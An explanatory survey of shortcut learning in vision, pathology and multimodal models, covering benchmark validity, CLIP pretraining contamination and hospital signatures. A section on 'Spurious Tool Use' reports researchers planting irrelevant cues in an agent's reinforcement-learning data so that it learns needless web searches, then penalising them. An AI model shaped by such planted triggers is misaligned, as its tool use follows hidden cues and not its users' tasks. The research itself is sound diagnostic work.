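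An outside dataset can hide a shortcut if it contains the same one. Models that Štefánik and colleagues trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on the five shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. This fits the earlier argument that a shift reveals a shortcut only if it makes the shortcut harmful. But shared shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was still the best guide to reliance. The researchers suspect that unusual text formats in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions affect the scores more than shortcuts do. With only ten models, small differences in τ mean little, though the gap between 0.81 and 0.09 is harder to dismiss. The SQuAD test may also have an advantage because the shortcut measure uses the same questions.

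### Matching the benchmark to the problem

When benchmarks rank methods differently, Bell and colleagues recommend choosing the benchmark most like one's own problem. A developer would calculate K for the new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best there. They tested this rule on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one, and compared it with choosing the method that had the best average over all benchmarks or over the valid ones.

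They report that choosing the method that did best on the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, though one of these was a tie and the margins on the other four were between 0.1 and 1.1 points. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures taken indoors and outdoors, this rule chose a method that scored 7.7 points below the one with the best average over valid benchmarks. Over all eight datasets, the rule averaged 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for choosing by the average over valid benchmarks and 71.5% for choosing by the average over all benchmarks. The valid-benchmark average always selected group resampling, so a simple way of balancing the data did about as well as a tailored choice.

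Calculating K also requires group labels and enough examples of the worst group. K cannot help with a shortcut that nobody has identified, and with two images per minority group it would be as unreliable as the accuracies in Delzer and Bender's validation sets.

Artificial datasets are instead useful for isolating one cause. Waterbirds combines its shortcut with unequal class sizes. UrbanCars has 4,000 training pictures in each class, according to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), so correcting a class imbalance cannot explain an improvement on UrbanCars. Because UrbanCars pictures consist of separate parts, researchers can also change one cue and keep everything else the same.

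Assembling benchmark pictures from separate parts makes some remedies look better than they would on ordinary photographs. Alavi's method trains on pictures with altered cues. On UrbanCars, where the parts are available and exact edits are possible, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% with exact edits and 72.0% with edits from an image generator. On CelebA, where no exact edits exist, it scored 42.8%, slightly below plain training. Pasted pictures can also confuse a model that has never trained on them. *SpurLens* (2025) warns that multimodal models may make mistakes on Waterbirds because the pictures are artificial rather than because the background misleads them.

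## Has large-scale pretraining solved these benchmarks?

The networks in DomainBed's original comparison started from weights pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs. Most recent work on the benchmark starts instead from CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that learn from hundreds of millions of captioned web images to give each image and its caption similar embeddings (lists of numbers). It can classify images without training on the task (zero-shot classification) by comparing an image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest phrase.

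The next table shows how far scores have risen. The first row is from *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The others are from *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025), which used a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million captioned images. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that averages the new weights with CLIP's original ones.

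| Model | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | DomainNet | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from ImageNet, plain training | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 40.9 | – |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 97.0 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 59.5 | 33.2 |
| CLIP, plain training | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 50.5 | 39.0 |
| CLIP, CLIPood | 96.8 | 83.4 | 88.3 | 63.6 | 58.5 |
| CLIP, training data include the test domain | 97.2 | 87.9 | 86.2 | 70.4 | 92.4 |

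On the first four datasets, CLIPood averages 83.0%, compared with 67.6% for the older network. Zero-shot CLIP averages 81.1% without using any training images from the benchmark, so most of the increase comes from pretraining. Plain training on the benchmark's images made CLIP worse on all four datasets.

FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP with the same loss used in pretraining, has the highest score on the WILDS dataset iWildCam, at 46.0. But larger networks, other kinds of pretraining and new methods have also contributed to progress on WILDS, so the effect of web data alone is unclear.

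### Removing the drawings from the training data

DomainBed holds out one domain during training, but this is a weak test of generalization if the network saw that domain in pretraining. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images most similar to several test sets and found that CLIP models trained on the rest lost little accuracy. This seemed to rule out similar training images as the explanation for CLIP's performance.

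A follow-up study came to a different conclusion. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that removing near copies of the test sketches leaves all the other sketches in place. At least 6.4% of the earlier study's pruned training set still consisted of what they call renditions, such as drawings, paintings and clip art. They therefore removed the whole domain:

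1. They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The main criterion was texture, which is detailed in natural images and flat or simplified in renditions.
2. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images classified as natural really were.
3. They applied the classifiers to about 200 million images, which remained after removing near duplicates from LAION-400M. This yielded 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.
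4. They used the same classifiers to clean the test sets, several of which mixed the two domains.
5. They trained CLIP models from scratch on the natural images and on other sets of the same size.

The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| 57 million training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
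| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When the training data contained no renditions, accuracy on renditions was less than half as high, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The second row is the best comparison, because random web images also include many ambiguous pictures that the natural set lacks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

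The models generalised somewhat, since 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. Models that had seen more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The largest training set was much smaller than those of deployed models. However, the relative loss on renditions was about the same for sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so the researchers expect it to persist at larger scales. The experiment does not establish why accuracy fell, since either reliance on texture or general difficulty with an unfamiliar style would produce such a drop.

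### Splitting DomainBed by what CLIP had learned

Teterwak and colleagues looked for a way to predict which test images a fine-tuned CLIP would get right. For each image, they calculated an alignment score before any fine-tuning:

alignment score = cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the embedding of its correct label

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. A high score means pretraining had already connected the image with its label.

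The researchers then cleaned the five datasets. In samples of 100 images per score interval, many of the lowest-scoring images had wrong labels. Among those scoring between 0.10 and 0.15, 34% were mislabeled in Terra Incognita, 33% in DomainNet and 28% in Office-Home, so the researchers discarded everything below 0.15. They also discarded images above 0.4, which often scored that high because CLIP recognized the label written in the image. This second cut removed at most 0.15% of any dataset.

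Finally, they split the remaining images at a score of 0.21, where accuracy began to rise steeply. They call this choice somewhat subjective and published the scores so that others could choose a different threshold. They trained every method on the full datasets and measured accuracy separately on the two groups of images. The table shows averages over the five datasets. MIRO keeps the network's features close to those of the pretrained model, and MPA averages the weights over the course of training.

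| Method | Well aligned (0.21 to 0.4) | Poorly aligned (0.15 to 0.21) | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| Plain training | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% | 75.0% |
| MPA | 79.8% | 53.0% | 73.6% |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Training data include the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

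Every method did far worse on the poorly aligned images. For zero-shot CLIP this is nearly true by definition, because it picks the label most similar to the image, and when the correct label scores low, another label often scores higher. Fine-tuning seldom repaired these errors, which is a more informative result. On the poorly aligned part of PACS, CLIPood corrected 62 of zero-shot CLIP's 160 errors. On the well-aligned part, it corrected 70 errors but introduced 179 new ones.

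Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretraining and fail to learn new features that generalise. The last row of the table suggests a weaker conclusion. Excluding Terra Incognita, CLIPood loses 24 points of accuracy between the well-aligned and the poorly aligned images, but a model trained on the test domain loses 16. Much of the drop therefore comes from images that are hard or still mislabelled. Among images with alignment scores between 0.15 and 0.20, 11–12% of the sampled labels in DomainNet and Office-Home were wrong.

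Terra Incognita is the exception. On its poorly aligned photographs, CLIPood scored 19.9%, compared with 83.2% for a model trained on photographs from the test camera. The photographs are evidently recognisable, but the network had not learned to recognise them from pretraining or from the other cameras' photographs.

### Similar images and familiar domains

Teterwak and colleagues also tested whether a model does better on a test image if its pretraining data contained a similar one. They searched LAION-400M for each test image's nearest neighbour and found exact copies of some. Yet similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. When they split the datasets by similarity instead of alignment, average accuracy was 76% on images with closer matches and 70% on the others, and on VLCS it was slightly higher on the images with less similar matches.

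This need not contradict the contamination argument, because the two experiments vary different things. Teterwak and colleagues compared images within one pretrained model, which had seen drawings of every kind. Their result cannot show how that model would have done without drawings, which is what Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured. A network can learn to recognize sketches from thousands that do not closely resemble the test ones. A close match may also help little if its caption does not mention the object. Together, the studies suggest that seeing the test style in training matters a great deal, and much more than seeing near copies of the test images.

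### Leakage from ImageNet

Contamination predates CLIP. DomainBed's standard ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and many of the benchmark's test domains also consist of photographs. To see how much this pretraining helped, Yu and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer and so depends more on the pretrained features.

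On Office-Home, linear probing averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. On PACS, the two scored about the same when photographs were the hidden domain (97.7% and 97.4%), but fine-tuning did far better on sketches (77.1% against 45.9%). Linear probing usually did relatively better on test domains that more closely resembled ImageNet. Its advantage disappeared when the network was pretrained on images without labels. One such network scored 43.4% on Office-Home with linear probing and 57.3% with fine-tuning. The researchers infer that the labels are a major source of the leak.

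They then reran ten methods, starting from networks pretrained without labels, and held out two domains at once on the two largest datasets. RSC rose from seventh place to second, while Fishr, a newer method, fell from third to eighth with a ResNet-50 and to sixth with a vision transformer. With the vision transformer, these changes in rank reflect small differences in score, since eight of the ten methods scored between 71.2% and 72.0%. SWAD, however, which also averages weights during training, came first under all three kinds of pretraining and beat plain training by 2.0 to 3.3 points, so its gain evidently does not depend on leaked labels.

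*Domain Generalization In-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the standard domains differ enough to test CLIP. It scores how unfamiliar each domain is relative to another and finds that the domains within a benchmark cluster together. The paper therefore tests CLIP on 33 varied datasets after fine-tuning it on ImageNet. The more a dataset differed from ImageNet in its images and class names, the less fine-tuning helped (correlation of −0.76). On the most different datasets, every method that updated the whole network did worse than zero-shot CLIP.

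The same team tried to approximate a CLIP that had never seen DomainNet's styles by training CLIP until its image network could no longer separate DomainNet pictures from random noise, while continuing its ordinary training on other captioned images. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on sketches and from 54.2% to 48.8% on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on ImageNet with two methods that keep the model close to its pretrained version lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions, from 52.7% to 33.2% with MIRO and 45.8% with CLIPood.

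Son and colleagues' own method reached 62.2%, but it also trains on 4,096 generated images in 512 styles, so renditions were not entirely new to it. The unlearning is only a rough substitute for retraining, because it also lowered average accuracy on the 33 other datasets by 5.6 points.

### Does an unseen domain still matter?

For someone who needs a working classifier, contamination is often a benefit. If CLIP recognises sketches, it doesn't matter in practice whether it generalised from photographs or learned from other sketches. Yu and colleagues recommend clean pretraining for comparing methods, but the strongest available pretrained weights for anyone who only wants high accuracy. The results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues can also support this view. Random web images include only about 8–14% clear renditions, yet training on them more than doubled accuracy on renditions. Collecting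 some examples of a missing domain may therefore be more effective than inventing a method to do without them. If deployed models have been trained on almost every kind of image, a test on an unseen domain measures a situation that rarely arises in use.

This argument is strong for clip art and weaker for data that rarely appear on the web. Yu and colleagues mention medicine, where privacy and cost limit data collection. Wildlife camera images are another example, as CLIP's scores on Terra Incognita show. The argument also holds only if familiarity with a domain protects against shortcuts within it, but a larger dataset can contain misleading correlations of its own.

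### CounterAnimal

Most robustness tests target the shortcuts of ImageNet models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test for the shortcuts of CLIP models. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a hard group. The dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal and about 13,100 photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

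Choosing photographs by a model's errors exaggerates that model's weakness, so results for other models are better evidence.

| CLIP model, from small to large | Training data | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's private data | 69.1% | 45.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% |
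| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, more carefully filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% |

The gap also appears in models with other architectures and training data, so it is not specific to the model used to select the photographs. Wang and colleagues found smaller gaps in larger models and in those trained on better-filtered data, while more data alone did not reliably help. The gap is smaller partly because these models are more accurate overall. In every row, errors are between 1.7 and 2 times as common on the hard photographs as on the easy ones.

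ImageNet models lost less accuracy between the two groups than CLIP models. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that CLIP models are not always more robust. However, the comparison favours the ImageNet models because no ImageNet model was used to choose the photographs. A test built from an ImageNet model's errors could easily give the opposite result.

Background may not explain the whole gap either. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings, and the gap barely changed for some CLIP models, staying at about 10 points for one and 6 for another. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species. All of these can change with the background, since a vulture in the sky looks different from one in a tree. CounterAnimal therefore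 shows that CLIP does worse in certain natural settings, but it does not measure how much of the loss comes from a background shortcut.

*From What to How* (2025) finds CLIP more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers, and larger versions of CLIP more robust than smaller ones. CLIP had more trouble with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, and with text in images.

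### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology has its own large pretrained networks, called foundation models, which learn from huge collections of tissue slides, mostly without labels. Developers then build diagnostic tools on their features. Such broad training might be expected to remove the sensitivity to hospitals that Camelyon17 exposed. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 small patches of tissue from five hospitals and five cancer types. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features and calculated

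robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

with both counts summed over all patches. An index below 1 means that similarity depends more on the hospital than on the cancer type. Only one model, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with an index of 1.2. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the features of another model, Phikon-v2, with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

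To test whether the hospital's signature affects diagnoses, de Jong and colleagues examined the errors of a classifier that assigns each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. They used only two cancer types, both with patches from all five hospitals, so by chance a fifth of the neighbours of the wrong cancer type would come from the patch's own hospital. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong-type neighbours did. The hospital's signature was therefore causing patches to be matched with the wrong cancer type.

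*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 20 models with PathoROB, a benchmark covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. All 20 had robustness deficits, and models with a lower robustness index generalised less well in diagnostic tasks. Analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had supplied almost only healthy samples.

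Scale helps somewhat. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB's version of the index, out of a maximum of 1. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). Kömen and colleagues also tried to correct the features without retraining the models by standardising the stain colours and removing differences between centres. This reduced the risk of serious errors but did not eliminate it.

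Recent attempts to retrain the models have gone further. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that the index rose by 0.05 to 0.37 for every model tested, to nearly 0.9 for most of them. The features still grouped tissue of the same class almost as well as before, so the gain did not come from discarding large amounts of biological information.

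*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (2026) tested seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours, varying only the stain or the scanner. It found encouraging robustness in three foundation models, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. Hospitals also differ in how they fix, cut and prepare tissue, which the experiment did not test.

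## Do today's language and multimodal models take shortcuts?

Anyone can count the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, but there is nothing comparable to count when a chatbot answers a question about a photograph, because the model learned from web-scale text and images rather than labelled examples of that task. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, consider it impractical to label every possible spurious attribute in such data.

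Researchers therefore have to reveal a shortcut by experiment. They can change the suspected cue without changing the correct answer, and a model that relies on the cue will change its answer anyway. They can also keep the cue but change the fact that decides the answer, and the same model will give its old answer. HANS tested language-inference models similarly, but its designers could also count the training examples that supported the suspected rule.

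### A cue that triggers the wrong tool

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running a program, before it answers. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, planted a cue in such training. They combined 500 factual questions, which a web search helps to answer, with 500 mathematics problems from the DeepMath collection, which suit a Python program. They added text to every factual question that had no bearing on whether a search was necessary. Depending on the training run, the text was a source label resembling an entry in a web index, a tag with the word "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between tags.

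The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for 30 steps and rewarded only correct final answers. They then gave it mathematics problems, with and without the cue, from DeepMath and from GSM8K, a set of school word problems not used in training. The table shows the rate of search calls, which were unnecessary on all of these problems.

| Cue in training | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
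|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (tested with the web-index label) | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

The first row shows that the web-index label does not prompt searches by itself. The agent learned the link from training.

Yang and colleagues extend worst-group error to agents, defining groups by the kind of task and whether the cue is present. In this training set, every factual question has the cue and no mathematics problem does, so two of the four groups are empty. Reweighting could not have helped, because the group on which the shortcut fails, mathematics with the cue, has no training examples to reweight.

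Error rates can miss this kind of shortcut, since an agent may run a useless search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. The researchers therefore define a spurious tool choice by two conditions:

P(tool | question, cue) ≫ P(tool | question)

P(correct | question, this tool) ≤ P(correct | question, any other choice)

They measure the first as the difference in tool calls between the two versions of each question. On GSM8K, the web-index label raised the search rate by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 84.4% to 83.0%, so the shortcut would hardly have shown up in worst-group accuracy. The answer instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

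The reverse experiment did not produce a clear shortcut. The researchers added code-related cues, such as a Python notebook header, to the mathematics problems and tested the agent on factual questions. The cues raised the rate of Python calls by at most 5.2 points, and some agents trained without them showed similar increases. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed at 45–50% on mathematics. Yang and colleagues infer that an agent forms such a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well.

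The meaning of the cue also matters. Adding code-related cues to the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. The evidence on competence is weaker because it comes from comparing two tasks that differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to train the agent until it also improved at mathematics, then check for the shortcut again.

The strength of the correlation made a large difference. With the answer instruction, searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points when all the training examples with the cue were factual questions, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

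To fix this, the researchers deducted 0.5 from the reward each time another model, GPT-5 Nano, judged a tool call unnecessary. The search rate on mathematics fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy on problems with the cue was higher than without the penalty in all six comparisons. But an agent that never searched would also pass this test. Results on factual questions would be needed to show that the agent still searches when it should.

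### Medical questions without the image

Researchers studying finished models usually have to look for cues in the test questions. They often test multimodal models, which accept both text and pictures, with questions about medical images, but the models can answer many of these questions without the image. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) gives examples from two older datasets. A model can say which organ belongs to the urinary system without seeing a scan, and "pneumonia" is a good guess when the question mentions a diseased lung. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft Research study of six flagship models including GPT-5, found that leading systems often guessed correctly without the image and changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt.

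*MIRAGE* (2026) divides a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. But lucky guesses inflate this ratio. With four answer options, a model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them would still keep a third of its accuracy.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the full question, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. Like the hypothesis-only tests of language inference, these results show that shortcuts are available, but not whether models use them when given the full question.

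To test whether models use particular cues, the researchers edited the answer options and left the image, the question and the correct answer unchanged. In one set of 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and removing this difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points when they removed telltale phrases about location or direction, and by 3.5 points when they removed words such as "always" and "never" that made wrong options look implausible. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits medically valid.

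After the length edits, the models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. This fits a preference for long or specific answers better than a general increase in difficulty, although the edits may also have made the edited options more plausible.

Wang and colleagues also assembled 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts. Accuracy on them was 5.2% without the image and 12.3% with only the options. Random guessing among five options would give 20%, so the text of many questions must lead these models to a wrong answer. This is probably a selection effect, because the researchers scored questions for dependence on the image when they built the set. They describe the set as "shortcut-mitigated" rather than free of shortcuts.

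### Counting legs in altered pictures

A model that recognises a dog can say it has four legs without counting them. To test for this, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All five scored 100% on the original pictures, but their average counting accuracy on the altered ones was 17.05%, and about three quarters of their answers were those expected for the unaltered object. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

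Some of those pictures were hard for other reasons, such as large numbers of items to count. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used mostly small numbers, in 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one altered, that differ only in the counted part. The 16 models tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8, averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, below the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

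People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the altered pictures are not much harder to see. These scores use the majority vote of 25 people per picture, so a typical individual would probably do somewhat worse.

The models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors on altered pictures. With three wrong options to choose from, random errors would match it about a third of the time. Some may be ordinary miscounts, because a model that misses one of five legs also arrives at four. But several further results suggest that recognising the object contributes to the errors:

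- Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points.
- Replacing the object's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference, so the expectation seems to come from the picture.
- Models gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with a part removed, but for only 22–36% of those with a part added.

Warning the models that some pictures had been altered also raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. The main tests ran with reasoning switched off. Turning it on added an average of 3.8 points for four models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families, but the researchers did not try it with GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5. The sixteen models tested did not include newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The rise from 17% in the earlier study to 49.5% is not evidence of progress, because the two studies used different pictures.

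The problem extends beyond counting. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on original pictures to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Most wrong answers again matched prior knowledge instead of the picture. Showing the original and altered pictures together reduced the problem for many models but did not eliminate it.

### Misleading objects in photographs

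An unaltered photograph can also contain a misleading cue, such as a person holding an umbrella on a sunny day. Yang, Lee and colleagues collected 124 such cases in the SpuriVerse benchmark. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, and GPT-4o and human reviewers looked for errors that a spurious cue could explain. For each remaining question, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

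| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o's low score on the original photographs results largely from how the researchers chose them. The other models' scores are more informative, since they also fell below random guessing. The last column overstates the effect of the cue because it covers different questions, which may be easier. The generated pictures without the cue allow a fairer comparison, but the selection rule favoured cases with a large difference.

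Asking GPT-4o to identify possible spurious features before answering raised its accuracy on the original photographs from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After training on generated pictures with misleading cues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues absent from the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues suggest that it learned to ignore distractions in general. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14%, so it may instead have learned a new shortcut, avoiding the most obvious answer, much as BERT learned to reject inferences from passive sentences.

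### Correct once and correct every time

People no longer outscore the best models on some text-based trick questions. SimpleBench contains over 200 multiple-choice questions, some worded to invite a wrong answer. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The benchmark's maintainers wrote that this was higher than every tested model's score, including the 81.9% of Claude Fable, the leader at the time, but they have since crossed out that statement.

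Pictures remain more difficult, according to *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). This Google benchmark has 544 simple questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family differ in wording, objects or layout but share the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts.

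The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt and passing 92.4% of families, while Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of wrong answers involved positions, directions or paths and 23% involved counting. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text.

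Each family in the benchmark grew from a question that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the benchmark does not estimate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at these initial questions, and they were not asked for 16 correct answers in a row.

A gap between the two scores would appear even if every error were random. If a model is right 97.8% of the time and its errors are independent, it passes a family with probability

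0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

Astra's actual pass rate was 92.4%, so its errors are concentrated in a small number of families. Those families could contain a misleading cue, but they could also contain small objects or tangled paths that the model has trouble seeing.

Inconsistency on an identical question is even weaker evidence of a shortcut. If a model answers the same question correctly three times and incorrectly once, the cues are the same each time, so the difference comes from randomness in how it generates its answers. A shortcut can also produce consistent answers, as when a model says "four" for every picture of a dog. To test for shortcuts with these families, researchers would have to write variants that differ only in whether a suspected cue points to the correct answer, then check whether errors are more common when it does not.
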